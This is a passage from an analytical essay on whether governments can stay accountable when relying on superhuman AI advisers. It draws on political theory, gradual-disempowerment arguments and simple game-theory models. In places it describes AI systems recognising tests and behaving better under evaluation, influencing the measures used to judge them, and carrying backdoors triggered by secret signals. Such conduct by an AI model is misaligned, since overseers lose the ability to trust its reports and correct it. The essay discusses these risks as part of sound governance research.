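| Self-referential | Developers set, run and interpret their own tests | AI companies' voluntary commitments | No |

Trade secrecy is the easiest obstacle to deal with. COMPAS, a statistical model that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, predicts about as accurately as untrained volunteers. Anyone with statistical training could assess it if the company had to disclose its method.

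Disclosure tells an overseer much less about an AI system than about a nuclear programme. Inspectors can count centrifuges, but tests can't show that an AI system lacks an ability, only that it has one. Rost cites research in which frontier models recognised evaluations with nearly 80% accuracy, and argues that even full access to a model's weights and training logs may not reveal how it will behave once in use. If an AI tax adviser behaved more carefully whenever it recognised a test, publishing its test results would give parliament false confidence. Rost may be too pessimistic, since Anthropic's translation tool did detect unspoken awareness of testing. But that took new research as well as access to the model, and a disclosure law can provide only the access.

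Rost rated six cases on six requirements of legitimate authority. AI companies' voluntary commitments fell short on all six requirements, and sentencing software fell short on three. Medical devices fell short on only one, although many are more sophisticated than the sentencing software, and Rost credits the US regulator's legal powers and long experience. The companies chose to make their commitments voluntary, so legislators could change part of the opacity around the most capable systems. Rost presents the scheme as a set of hypotheses, and it should be read that way, because one analyst chose the criteria and made all the ratings, and another might reasonably have rated the borderline cases differently. The six cases also don't separate the effect of a system's capability from the effect of weak oversight, since the most capable systems happen to have the weakest institutions overseeing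 them.

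## Is this different from relying on human experts?

Long before AI, governments acted on advice they could not check. Few health ministers can assess an epidemiologist's model, and few defence ministers can tell whether a general's campaign plan will work. Willard (1990) argues in *Authority* that public decision-makers cannot avoid relying on expert testimony, and that telling them to master every complex field is no solution. Perhaps an AI adviser is just another expert the minister takes on trust, and the tax reform raises no new problem.

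### Trusting experts without evidence

Hardwig (1985) argues in *Epistemic Dependence* that it is often rational to rely on what other people know for beliefs that one cannot support oneself. Suppose a finance minister believes that a tax cut will lose money because the ministry's chief economist says so. The minister has no evidence about the tax cut itself, but has good reasons to think that the economist has studied the question properly. In Hardwig's view this can be enough, even if the minister could never carry out the study and would not understand it. A minister who insisted on working everything out alone would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs.

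Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and the team then split into five groups to examine more than two million pictures. Hardwig observes that many coauthors of such a paper will not know how a given number in it was obtained. Experts therefore already rely on arguments that no single person can check, so the adviser's 400 pages are not troubling merely because they are too much for one economist to check.

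Hardwig allows a layperson to reject an expert's view on some grounds, for example that the expert is biased, lying or covering for colleagues. He notes that these suspicions matter much more to laypeople than to the expert's peers, who can test the argument itself and will find out if something is wrong with it. Each part of the physics paper, for instance, was the work of people whom other specialists could question. But if an AI adviser reasons far better than any economist, its only peers are other AI systems. The finance minister was always a layperson about tax, and now the ministry's and the opposition's economists are too.

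Even ordinary deference to human experts weakens accountability. Willard thinks that accepting what authorities say is presumptively rational but tends to close off debate.

### What central banks can and cannot show

The independent central bank is probably the best existing model of accountable deference. Many democracies let a central bank set interest rates because elected politicians are tempted to stimulate the economy for short-term gain. *Depoliticizing Democracy* (Pettit, 2004) defends such arrangements on the principle that nobody should be judge in their own cause. It compares them to electoral commissions, which draw constituency boundaries under strict guidelines that all sides have had to accept. In both cases, parliament keeps ultimate control but exercises it indirectly.

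In the paper on cognitive comparability, Rost describes how central banks are held accountable. They publish minutes and hold press conferences, their leaders have to testify to the legislature, and politicians control appointments. A published inflation target makes it easier to hold them accountable. If the target is 2% and prices rise by 6%, a member of parliament who doesn't understand the bank's model of the economy can still see that the bank missed its target.

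Parliament can use the target to decide when to ask questions, but someone still has to judge the answers. A governor might blame the 6% on energy prices, which could be true or an excuse, and legislators have staff economists who can help them decide which. Rost argues that central bank accountability works because legislators keep enough independent ability to assess the bank's performance, and an AI adviser might take that ability away.

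A ministry could still borrow the idea of a target. The forecast of 3% more revenue could serve as one, but "a fair distribution of the tax burden" could not, since people disagree about what it means. Rost suggests confining a superhuman system to areas where people can judge it by outcomes. This is sensible but would be hard to maintain. A central bank's job is narrow partly because nobody expects its economists to be good at everything. A legislature that liked a superhuman system's results on tax would have good reason to hand over pensions as well, and in a financial crisis few politicians would want to exclude the most capable adviser available from banking policy.

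### Do rulers and ruled need comparable minds?

Rost thinks there is a deeper difference. Theories of legitimate government assume what Rost calls cognitive comparability, a rough parity between the minds of those who govern and those they govern. A diligent citizen can in principle follow a judge's 200-page opinion, however difficult, because the two think in similar ways. Rost distinguishes this difficulty from incomprehensibility, where people cannot follow the reasoning even with full access to it, because it uses mental operations that humans cannot perform.

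To test what depends on comparability, Rost imagines an AI system far more capable than any human institution, with binding authority over a limited field. Human institutions can override or dissolve it, its mandate lapses unless they periodically renew it, and it at least tries to do its job. Rost tries each of six requirements on an existing institution, then applies them to the imagined system.

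| Requirement | What it demands | Existing institution | Rost's verdict on the AI authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can assess the reasons for its decisions | Sentencing software | Fails, and needs new political theory |
| Accountability | It has to explain itself and can face sanctions | Central banks | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | Roman dictators | Depends on technical progress |
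| Non-domination | The people it governs can effectively contest its decisions | European Commission | Fails, and needs new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | It acts only where lower levels of government cannot | National parliaments' power to object to EU laws | Fails, but better institutions might help |
| Resilience | Government can carry on if it breaks down | Financial regulation after 2008 | Fails, but better institutions might help |

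The two repairable failures have fairly familiar remedies. An independent body could enforce written limits on what the system may decide, and several AI systems could check each other so that one breakdown would not be catastrophic. Rost sees no comparable remedy for the failures of legitimacy and non-domination. A better committee to hear the system's reasons will not help if no committee could follow them. The usual remedy for domination, replacing officials or narrowing their mandate, does not work well when the system's power comes from being more capable than everyone else.

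Rost's most useful observation is that the requirements for accountability fail together when nobody can independently evaluate a system. Its disclosures, its answers and any decision to punish it all become less meaningful. With a central bank, each check can make up for weakness in another. The bank can be secretive about its reasoning and still have to answer to a committee, and parliament can replace its governor whatever the committee thinks. The problem is the same for a minister who follows an AI adviser as for an AI authority, because parliament needs the same ability to evaluate the advice at every stage.

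An obvious objection is that Rost's premises guarantee the conclusion. The requirements come from theories that say rulers owe people reasons they can understand, so a system defined as incomprehensible must fail them. Rost replies that existing institutions get varied results, with central banks doing fairly well and sentencing software partly failing. That shows that some institutions can meet the requirements, but not that the AI authority could have. Rost's better reply is that the exercise exposes an assumption nobody had needed to state.

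Rost may also be wrong to expect the reasoning to be incomprehensible. Rost argues that a superhuman system would lose its advantage if it could reason only in ways humans understand. But the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture was extremely hard to find and very easy to check. An AI adviser might likewise get some of its advantage from searching through millions of tax schedules, and then explain the best one in a way economists could follow. Rost accepts that if better research tools could make the reasoning accessible, the failure of legitimacy would become a technical problem.

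### Why being right may not be enough

Rost draws on four older arguments about who should have power. They differ on how much expertise should count, and none was written about AI.

In *On Democracy*, the political scientist Robert Dahl (1998) argues against guardianship, the idea, going back to Plato, that the people who know best should rule. He accepts that people sensibly follow their doctors' advice. But a patient who does so has not given the doctor the power to decide whether the treatment happens, and a government can enforce its decisions with prison. Dahl quotes the adage that experts should be "on tap, not on top". He also argues that governing requires ethical judgments and trade-offs that science cannot settle, that even people who agree on the ends face great uncertainty about the means, and that power tends to corrupt whoever has it. Guardians would therefore need exceptional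 virtue as well as exceptional knowledge. Choosing the first guardians and getting rid of bad ones would also be a practical problem.

A very capable AI system would weaken only part of this case. It might know much more than any human about how to reduce poverty, and it has no relatives to appoint to office. But its developer might have interests of its own, training can give a system aims nobody intended, and people would still have to decide how much growth to give up for a more equal distribution of income. Rost similarly argues that a superhuman system might meet the knowledge requirements that Dahl thought no human could, so the rest of the argument would have to hold without the objection about knowledge.

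In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund (2009) grants that political questions can have better and worse answers and that some people know them better than others. He denies that this gives those people a right to rule, and calls the inference the expert/boss fallacy. A doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most citizens never consented to their government, so its authority needs another justification, which Estlund thinks must be acceptable from every reasonable point of view. Reasonable people disagree about who the experts are, so expertise alone does not meet this standard. Similarly, even if one religion were true, its followers could not justify ruling everyone else by pointing out that they were right.

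This does not entirely rule out putting experts in charge. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), Estlund argues against giving economists more votes, because some reasonable citizens could doubt their superiority. He adds in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006) that "What makes you boss?" can sometimes have a satisfactory answer. An AI system with a long public record of accurate forecasts might come closer to general acceptance than economists do. But the record would cover only predictions, and reasonable people could accept all of them while rejecting the system's view of what is fair. A common reply to Estlund is that his standard is too strict, because some reasonable people could reject democracy too.

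Joseph Raz's theory of authority is the most favourable to AI. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz argues that subjecting one's will to someone else's can be justified when the authority helps people do what they already have reason to do. He calls this the service conception. The main condition, given in a later discussion, *The Service Conception*, is that a person acts better on the reasons that already apply to her if she intends to follow the authority than if she doesn't. Raz adds that getting the matter right must be more important than deciding for oneself. The finance minister already has reason to raise revenue without destroying jobs. If following the adviser does this more reliably than the ministry's own judgment, the adviser meets the main condition, whether or not anyone understands how it reasons.

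People need some way of knowing that the condition holds. Rost points out that this means comparing results under the adviser with what would have happened otherwise, and that a superhuman system could anticipate and influence the measures people use to judge it. *Authority and Expertise* argues that following experts is useful only if it is easier than judging the issue oneself, and that people in a divided society will often have reason to trust different experts, so no single expert has authority over everyone. The same could easily happen with AI systems from rival companies. Raz responds to critics who think political authority requires a special bond between rulers and ruled, which a theory about useful service leaves out. *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* also argues that his main condition does not capture when a democratic authority is legitimate.

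As Rost explains, Philip Pettit holds that people are unfree when someone has unchecked power to interfere with them, even if that person is kind and never uses it. Pettit's remedy is to let citizens act as editors of the laws that their representatives write. Newspaper editors control an article when they change it, and also when the writer tones it down to avoid a fight. They share responsibility even for an article they leave alone, because they could have stopped it if it had not been good enough. But an editor who cannot read the article's language can only refuse to print it, without knowing whether it is good.

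### When advice turns into authority

An adviser with no formal power escapes several of these objections, because it has no authority that needs justifying and parliament can ignore its advice. Estlund compares democratic laws to jury verdicts, which are binding even when wrong, because a trial has some tendency to reach the truth and is a procedure that people of different outlooks can accept. By that standard, a tax law that parliament debated and passed is binding even if the idea came from an AI.

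But Dahl's point about trade-offs applies from the first recommendation. The eleven brackets already favour some people over others, and a minister who sees them as a technical result may not notice there was a choice to make.

The other objections become stronger as following the advice becomes a habit. On Raz's account, an authority's instruction replaces a person's own weighing of the reasons, whereas advice is something to weigh. A ministry that adopts every recommendation without considering alternatives is therefore treating the adviser as an authority, even if the adviser's formal role is only to advise. Estlund's comparison also becomes less reassuring, because a jury that always adopted an expert witness's conclusion would add nothing to the expert's reliability, and a parliament that only approved the adviser's bills would add little to the adviser's.

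Courts have tried to keep advice separate from authority. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS reoffending scores in sentencing but required warnings about the tool's limitations. Rost reads the decision as allowing the scores to inform a sentence but not determine it, and thinks this is workable because judges can still form their own view of a defendant. In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (2025), Revel and Pénigaud draw a similar line for AI tools that summarise what the public wants. They think the results should serve as compasses that help people find a direction, not as binding decisions. They also warn that people may come to rely too much on these tools and mistake their outputs for the public's judgment.

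Leaders who have formal power do not always use it. *Principals with Agency* (2022) examines two decisions in which civilian leaders eventually adopted the military's preferred policy, although the president had at first wanted the opposite. Conditions differed greatly between the two cases, and the study concludes that the civilians chose to defer rather than being forced to by their access to information. This supports the view that deference to AI would continue an old habit. It also means that a minister cannot excuse deferring to AI by saying there was no alternative.

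The share of advice a minister accepts is a poor measure of whether the minister still has control. In Pettit's view, editors who accept a hundred good articles in a row still have control if they would have rejected a bad one. A ministry could test whether its officials would reject bad advice by occasionally inserting a deliberately flawed recommendation. If officials catch only crude mistakes, their approval should give parliament little reassurance about subtle ones.

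### Experts that a ministry can copy

A ministry can copy, test and question AI advisers almost without limit, an advantage over human experts that arguments about comparable minds tend to neglect. A chief economist may work on a dozen major tax reforms in a career, too few to tell skill from luck, but Vivalt could test a single model on hundreds of forecasts. Copying also makes it easy to test for sycophancy, because different officials can have the same conversation with separate copies of a model, whereas a human expert would remember the earlier conversations.

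Such tests do not require officials to understand the adviser's reasoning. If two copies of the adviser with the same information give incompatible forecasts, at least one forecast is wrong. An economist can change a single assumption, such as how strongly people respond to tax rates, and see whether the recommendation moves in a plausible direction. These tests partly replace the expert peers on whom Hardwig's argument depends.

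Copies are less useful as independent opinions, because they tend to make the same mistakes. If each answer has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and any two errors have correlation $\rho$, the average of $n$ answers has an error variance of

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

If the errors of copies of one AI system have a correlation of 0.8, averaging ten answers reduces the typical error by about 9%, and averaging a thousand reduces it by only about 11%. Averaging the answers of ten advisers whose errors had a correlation of 0.2 would reduce it by 47%. A ministry would therefore gain much more from a few systems with different training than from a thousand copies of one.

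Unlimited questioning has a similar weakness. Hardwig points out that a layperson can cross-examine an expert, but only someone with the same expertise can tell whether an objection is a good one. An official can ask the adviser about the fourth bracket a thousand times and catch it contradicting itself, but a consistent answer may still be wrong. The official also learns little from any of these tests if the adviser recognises it as a test.

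## Does competition force leaders to follow AI advice?

A minister who distrusts an AI adviser can ignore it, but may be at a disadvantage if other countries and parties do well by following theirs. Some writers expect this disadvantage to become so large that leaders have no real choice. The pressure to follow AI advice could come from rival states, rival parties, a shortage of time or the fear of blame. If any of these leaves a minister without an alternative, dismissing the minister when a policy fails makes little sense, and parliament loses its usual way of enforcing accountability.

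Competition rewards good results, and deferring to an adviser is only one way to get them. A finance ministry that asks an AI for advice, checks what it can and rejects the occasional recommendation may do better than one that accepts everything. Competition could therefore force leaders to consult an AI long before it forces them to defer to one. Leaders should count as forced to follow advice only if refusing would probably remove them from office or leave the country unable to defend itself. If refusing would only slow growth a little or lose a few seats in parliament, they are tempted to follow the advice but still free to reject it.

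### Rival states

Gradual disempowerment is a slow loss of human influence as institutions come to rely on AI instead of people, without any sudden takeover. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues described the risk in 2025. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz defends their argument in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, on his blog thezvi. The argument starts from the fact that governments need citizens to work and pay taxes as well as vote, so a government that treats them badly enough weakens itself. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and one of Kulveit's coauthors, extends the argument in an interview with Rob Wiblin for the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours. He argues that democracy spread because it helped countries compete, since schooling people and letting them vote made a country richer and stronger in war.

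AI could remove this protection step by step, without any AI system disobeying anyone. A government hands some official work to AI systems because they are better or cheaper. Its rivals do the same, and any government that keeps people in those jobs falls behind. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* quotes Kulveit and colleagues, who expect politicians to keep making the decisions in name while increasingly asking AI systems what laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. Human decision-making may then look like "an inefficiency or security risk". A government funded by taxes on AI profits instead of wages also has less reason to keep its citizens happy. They can still vote, but the government loses less by ignoring them between elections.

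This explains why states would use AI better than it explains why a leader would have to accept a particular recommendation. If the finance minister rejects the eleven tax brackets, the country may lose some revenue, but no rival can quickly take advantage of that. But a government whose enemy uses AI to plan attacks in minutes may be unable to defend itself if its generals spend a day considering each response, so "compulsory" is accurate for military decisions of that kind. Industrial policy falls in between, because a rival's better choices would take years to show, leaving time to change course.

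### Could rivals agree to keep people in charge?

The main objection to the gradual disempowerment argument is that only a few people would have to cooperate to stop it from happening. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, points out that a handful of countries and companies lead in AI and that perhaps dozens of people control them. If their AI systems are truthful, these people will learn that they are about to lose power and will badly want to prevent it. They also deal with each other repeatedly, which makes it easier to cooperate.

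A simple model shows when repeated dealings help. Suppose two countries choose every year whether officials must review AI recommendations. If both require review, each gets a benefit of 3. If neither does, each gets 2, because mistakes slip through. A country that drops review while the other keeps it gets 4 that year by moving faster. Let $\delta$ be the weight a country gives to next year's benefit compared with this year's, and suppose that each would respond to cheating by abandoning review for good. Keeping the agreement is then worthwhile if

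$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; 4+\frac{2\delta}{1-\delta}$$

which is true whenever $\delta$ is at least 0.5. Most governments care about next year at least half as much as this one. But if cheating once brought a benefit of 20, say through a decisive military advantage, $\delta$ would have to be at least 0.94. An agreement is therefore hardest to sustain in the area where refusing AI advice is most dangerous.

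The model also assumes that each country can tell when the other is cheating. Outsiders can count missile silos by satellite, but they can't see whether a minister thought about a recommendation before signing it. Mowshowitz argues that if countries can't agree to pause AI development, they are even less likely to agree to limit its use. He also doubts that mandatory human oversight would achieve much if the overseers know that the AI makes better decisions and that they may be replaced for slowing it down.

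The economist Tyler Cowen, whom Mowshowitz quotes, also objects to the argument. He asks when humans were ever in control, and doubts that AI systems in China and America would collude against people. He considers lasting checks and balances much more likely. Mowshowitz replies that the argument does not involve collusion. He argues that competition between AI systems pushes their owners to take people out of decisions, so more rivalry makes the problem worse. This is a fair correction, but the disagreement mostly depends on how strong the competition would be, which the reply doesn't show.

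*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that ordinary citizens could lose influence, but treats a concentration of power among a few people as more likely. It estimates that a future in which AI does what people want but everyone still loses power is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Duvenaud answers that formal power can become empty, as it did for kings who once owned everything and ended up as figureheads. But kings often gave up power because of violence or the threat of it. Charles I of England, for instance, was executed after losing a civil war. The disagreement matters less for accountability, because if parliament can't evaluate the advice behind a president's decisions, voters have lost control whether the president is firmly in charge or just signing what the AI recommends.

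According to the same notes, handing decisions to AI might not be bad, because people are often selfish and incompetent. Keeping them in charge of decisions that a well-aligned AI would make better could be like letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. This view is reasonable if the AI is known to be well aligned, but neither a minister looking at 400 pages of tax advice nor parliament knows that it is.

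### Rival parties

Duvenaud expects politicians to become "passthroughs" for systems like ChatGPT, and thinks this will look good at first. Politicians already depend on human advisers. In his view, politicians who use AI will get more done and represent voters better, so their rivals will copy them. Some candidates will campaign on keeping humans in charge, but he thinks competitive pressure will stop them from keeping that promise in office, and voters will then elect someone else who makes the same promise and breaks it too.

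Legislators from all the main parties in Sweden already seem to use AI to write motions. The claim that competition will force leaders to follow AI advice is less convincing. Duvenaud's examples of promises that governments can't keep are mostly about slowing automation, which could greatly reduce a country's growth. Keeping a promise that a minister will personally understand every tax bill would reduce growth much less. Similarly, hardly any serious party now campaigns without pollsters, but leaders still ignore them on issues they care about. Competition probably forces parties to consult AI but not to defer to it, though deferring is still tempting.

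The competitive pressure to follow AI advice changes if only some parties have access to the best system. In the 2023 Marginal Revolution post *AGI and the division of powers within government*, Cowen imagines an AI that evaluates policies and manages geopolitics better than humans do, and designs the most effective election campaigns. He sees few problems if everyone can use it. But if it is expensive, or if the government restricts it for security reasons, somebody has to decide who in government may use it.

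Cowen mostly asks questions, but many of them suggest that the executive might control access to the system. A president could claim that it is a kind of weapon and might be able to veto other people's access. The security services might get a veto over elected politicians. Members of Congress might gain a large advantage over challengers, and a party that won the presidency and both houses might have the system to itself. Cowen wonders whether this would amount to a fourth branch of government. For Britain, he asks whether the opposition would have equal access, and whether someone could found a small party just to get access. He also suspects that coalitions would become more fragile, because a junior partner could demand equal access.

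An opposition without access to the government's AI system would struggle to hold the government to account. In committee, it would be questioning advice from a system it couldn't consult, and at the election it would face a government with better campaign advice. Parliament could deal with much of this by law, for example by giving opposition parties and the parliamentary library the same access as ministers, but it would have to do so before a government got used to the advantage.

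### No time to check

Reviewing advice takes time, and in some situations that is expensive. Let $p$ be the chance that a recommendation is wrong, $k$ the share of mistakes that reviewers catch, $L$ the cost of acting on a mistake and $c$ the cost of the delay. If the reviewers can prevent any mistake they catch, a review is worth its cost when

$$p\,k\,L > c$$

Suppose that in a banking crisis a bad decision costs £10 billion and each day's delay costs £200 million. If one AI recommendation in ten is wrong and reviewers catch half of the mistakes, a day's review saves £500 million on average, which is more than the delay costs. If the AI improves until only one recommendation in 25 is wrong, but its reasoning becomes so difficult that reviewers catch only a fifth of the mistakes, the same review saves £80 million on average, which is less than the delay costs. Progress in AI could easily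 reduce both the error rate and the share of errors that reviewers catch. A ministry might therefore stop checking for sensible reasons, without anyone deciding as a matter of principle to hand over control.

The calculation omits two other benefits of review, which keeps officials in practice and gives the minister something to tell parliament. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that institutions will treat human deliberation as a bottleneck, and that people will get worse at it with less practice. It proposes requiring human deliberation on some high-impact decisions even when this is slower. In Sahoo's simulations, the ability to govern without AI declines beyond recovery within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years if people can formally contest AI decisions and governments reserve some attention for less visible problems.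 Those figures depend on the model's assumptions and shouldn't be read as a forecast. Requiring deliberation makes sense even without them, and resembles requiring pilots to land by hand now and then.

Lack of time forces officials to defer to AI advice only when they must decide before anyone could finish reviewing it. This may happen during a cyberattack on the power grid, or a bank run that has to be stopped before markets open on Monday. Parliament can decide in advance which emergencies count, let emergency measures lapse after a few weeks and hold a full review afterwards. The tax reform doesn't qualify, because ministries spend months drafting tax bills. When a minister says there was no time to check one, the reason is usually that the checking started too late.

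### When ignoring advice looks like misconduct

Fear of blame could affect every kind of decision, including slow ones with no foreign rival. The researcher Carl Shulman made this argument on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2024, using the example of COVID-19 vaccines. A politician who pays in advance for a vaccine that turns out not to work will be embarrassed. One who orders too little is rarely blamed as clearly, even though the delay may do far more harm. Cautious politicians therefore order too little. Shulman then imagines a reliable AI called HonestGPT, whose recommendations everyone can see. Politicians who follow its advice can cite it to deflect blame, including for controversial decisions. Those who reject it "look much worse to the voters" if things go wrong.

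The podcast's written summary, *Carl Shulman on government and society after AGI*, explains why the change could be so sharp. A journalist who invents an interview will be fired because the rule is clear and the violation is easy to prove, but one who reports only the facts that suit one side usually gets away with it because people disagree about where fair selection ends. Leaders benefit from the same vagueness, since there is no agreed way to show a decision was irresponsible. If experience showed that following AI advice was wise, ignoring it might look less like an honest mistake and more like "fabricating your balance sheet". For example, refusing to fund pandemic prevention that everyone knew was worthwhile would seem like malpractice.

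Some made-up numbers show how strongly this could affect a leader. Suppose that the AI's recommendation has a 75% chance of success, and that the leader believes an alternative has an 80% chance. After a failure, voters remove the leader 30% of the time if the leader followed the advice, but 70% of the time if the leader rejected it. The chances of losing office are then

$$\text{follow: } 0.25 \times 0.30 = 7.5\% \qquad\quad \text{reject: } 0.20 \times 0.70 = 14\%$$

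Rejecting the advice is almost twice as dangerous for the leader, although the leader thinks it is better for the country. A leader who cares only about staying in office will reject it only if the alternative's chance of success, $q$, satisfies

$$(1-q)\times 0.70 < 0.075$$

which means that $q$ must be above about 89%. Put another way, the alternative has to fail less than 43% as often as the recommendation. That ratio stays the same however good the adviser becomes, so if the AI's advice succeeded 95% of the time, the leader would need an alternative that succeeded about 98% of the time.

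Following AI advice is tempting for a single decision, but closer to compulsory over a whole career. A leader who rejects the advice once still has an 86% chance of staying in office, and someone with strong convictions might accept that risk. Over ten such decisions, a leader who always follows the advice has a 46% chance of still being in office, compared with 22% for one who always rejects it. Leaders who habitually refuse would gradually disappear from politics, even if their own judgment was slightly better every time.

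The 30% figure also matters for accountability, because a leader who can point to the AI's recommendation keeps office after most failures. Voters therefore have less power to punish a bad policy when the AI recommended it. Parliament needs to see the advice in order to question the minister, but publishing it also gives the minister a better excuse for following it.

### Why this might improve government

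Shulman sees the pressure as a benefit. In the example, it hurts the country only because the leader's plan is better than the AI's, and leaders often overestimate their own plans. If the leader's plan had a 65% chance of success instead of 80%, rejecting the advice would lower the chance of success by 10 percentage points, and fear of blame would stop the leader from rejecting it. Whether the pressure helps the public depends on how often politicians are right when they disagree with a very good adviser. Shulman thinks many policy failures come from self-interest and bad information, which suggests that politicians are often wrong in these disagreements.

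Shulman uses the COVID-19 pandemic to show where better advice would have helped. The pandemic did more than $10 trillion of damage, so spending tens of billions of dollars a year on prevention would have been worthwhile. In Wuhan, local officials had reason to play down early cases because raising an alarm could hurt their careers. An AI adviser acting for the national government would have told them to report the cases, and following its advice would have protected them from blame. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention blocked other organisations' tests while its own was delayed. An AI adviser could have shown the president the damage this was doing, including to his chances of re-election. Shulman also thinks that the extra money spent on Operation Warp Speed, the US vaccine programme, should have been at least ten times as much, and that European governments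 lost $10 or $100 for every dollar they saved by haggling over vaccine prices.

Shulman chose these examples with hindsight, and the better policy in each now looks fairly obvious. But they show that fear of blame already distorts decisions. An official who hides an outbreak is responding to that fear as much as a future minister who defers to an AI, and with much worse results.

Wiblin raises several objections with Shulman. Some political questions may be impossible to answer without experiments, however intelligent the adviser. Many people might not trust the AI even if it had an excellent record. And politicians want power as well as good policy, so an opposition party might ask its own AI how to delay a vaccine until after the election. Shulman replies that some people already predict political events better than others, so skill must make a difference. Leaders can also act on advice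 without convincing everyone else. He says most people would be appalled by a party that made a pandemic worse, and that a party could get away with it mainly because voters tend to blame the wrong people. He thinks the political effect could be enormous if even 5% of voters used honest AI to work out who was responsible and voted accordingly.

All of this depends on people being able to tell that the AI is honest. Shulman gives the example of asking ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI and getting an answer that favours OpenAI. He also warns that a developer could train a system to behave normally until it receives a secret signal, and that nobody can yet reliably rule this out. His solution is to let people from different parties and countries build or audit the systems. If computer scientists on the left and the right each train an AI to make accurate predictions and get the same answers, voters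 have good reason to believe those answers, just as they can trust a finding about dinosaurs that scientists of every religion accept. His best guess is that AI will greatly improve public understanding, but he thinks it could also make things much worse.

Shulman's conditions also limit the pressure on leaders to follow AI advice. Ignoring advice can look like misconduct only if the advice is public, the adviser has a record on similar questions and trusted systems from different developers agree. A revenue forecast might eventually meet all three conditions, but a recommendation about how much pensioners should pay probably never will, because two honest systems could disagree about what is fair.

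### Voters who don't want an AI in charge

The blame example assumes that voters are angrier with a leader who ignored an AI than with one who obeyed it. The hostile reaction to the Swedish prime minister's use of chatbots suggests they might feel the opposite way. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) had 1,198 participants in the UK read short descriptions of how officials or AI systems handle taxes, welfare claims and bail. When a description mentioned only the benefits of AI, average trust in government rose from 3.21 to 3.71, but people also felt they had less control over important decisions.

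Mentioning drawbacks had a much larger effect. Of the people who read about human officials, 45.4% felt a loss of control, compared with 81.6% of those who read that the government could become dependent on AI. After reading about dependence, secrecy or the difficulty of challenging a decision, between 65.6% and 70.5% wanted the state to use less AI. Wuttke and colleagues suspect that early success will lead governments to use AI more widely, and that people will turn against it as they notice the drawbacks. That is plausible, but the experiment measured only how people respond to a paragraph about routine administration, not whom they would vote out after a failed policy.

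The answer makes a large difference to a leader. The table shows how good an alternative must be before a leader who wants to stay in office would choose it, with the AI's success rate held at 75%.

| Voters' reaction to a failure | Leader removed if advice followed | Leader removed if advice rejected | Alternative must succeed more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blame rejecting advice much more | 30% | 70% | 89% of the time |
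| Blame rejecting advice slightly more | 30% | 40% | 81% |
| Blame both equally | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Blame following advice much more | 70% | 30% | 42% |

Distrust of AI is therefore not a reliable safeguard. In the last row, a leader would reject good advice and choose a plan that fails more often than it succeeds. The leader makes the best choice for the country only when voters blame both kinds of failure equally.

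Voters may also divide along party lines. After Donald Trump left office, many of his supporters came to distrust the vaccines his administration had paid for. Shulman hopes that conservatives would accept unwelcome facts from an AI they regard as their own, such as Elon Musk's Grok. But he observes that people tend to choose news that confirms their views, and he expects some to want an AI that reasons normally about practical matters such as plumbing but rationalizes their politics. If each party has its own trusted AI, any leader who rejects one system's advice can use another's as an excuse, which weakens the pressure to follow any particular AI.

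Governments may be slow to use AI. Cowen (2025), in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, argues that inefficient sectors tend to become a larger part of the economy over time, and that governments run or subsidise many of them. He doesn't expect these sectors to adopt AI quickly or use it well. Slow adoption is likely to delay changes in tax offices and hospitals, where new software requires contracts, training and years of negotiation. It is less likely to keep leaders from deferring to AI, because a prime minister needs only a phone to ask a chatbot for advice.

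A government's own choices can also force it to defer to AI. Wuttke and colleagues point out that officials lose expertise when AI does their work, which makes it hard to go back. Suppose the finance ministry lets half its economists go because the AI adviser is better, and the ministry's own plans then succeed 60% of the time instead of 80%. Rejecting an AI plan with a 75% chance of success would now be a mistake, even if voters blamed the government equally for the failure of either plan. The next finance minister could truthfully tell parliament that there was no alternative. But parliament can still ask why the earlier minister chose to cut the economists, and it doesn't need to understand tax brackets to do so.

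## Can elected leaders still set the aims if AI does the analysis?

Politicians who cannot match an AI adviser's analysis might still choose the aims it serves. The adviser would work out how to achieve those aims, and voters would reward or punish the politicians for choosing them. A finance minister could tell parliament, "I wanted more revenue without losing jobs, and I asked the best available system how to get it." This division of work is much older than AI. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, take the distinction between politics and administration from a work of 1887 and describe the two as "indistinct".

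### Citizens choose the ends

The philosopher Thomas Christiano develops this idea in *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State* (2015). He argues that citizens are in charge if they choose society's aims and everyone else faithfully pursues them. The aims have to be fairly definite. They include limits on what a government may do and trade-offs for when aims conflict, such as how much revenue to give up to save a job. Christiano leaves these choices to citizens because people disagree deeply about values and have no publicly accepted standard for identifying experts on them.

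Voters rarely write the aims themselves. They mostly choose between packages of aims that parties and civil society groups put together, as Ivanković (2015) explains in *Christiano's Deliberative Expertism and Choice Architecture*.

Christiano originally thought it was enough for experts to pursue the citizens' aims, even if citizens couldn't tell whether they were. He changed his mind after criticism from the philosopher Snježana Prijić-Samaržija, and now thinks citizens need reasonable confidence that the experts are doing so. Citizens don't have to understand the science to have that confidence, because if a party relies on seriously deficient research, other experts have an incentive to expose it, and citizens will hear about it.

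This works best when understanding passes from one group to the next. Ivanković quotes Christiano's example of an economist who explains a policy to an analyst, who explains it to politicians and journalists, who explain it to everyone else. If economists can't follow the AI adviser's reasoning, they have little to explain to the analyst. Experts are also less likely to warn of a mistake they can't see.

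### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

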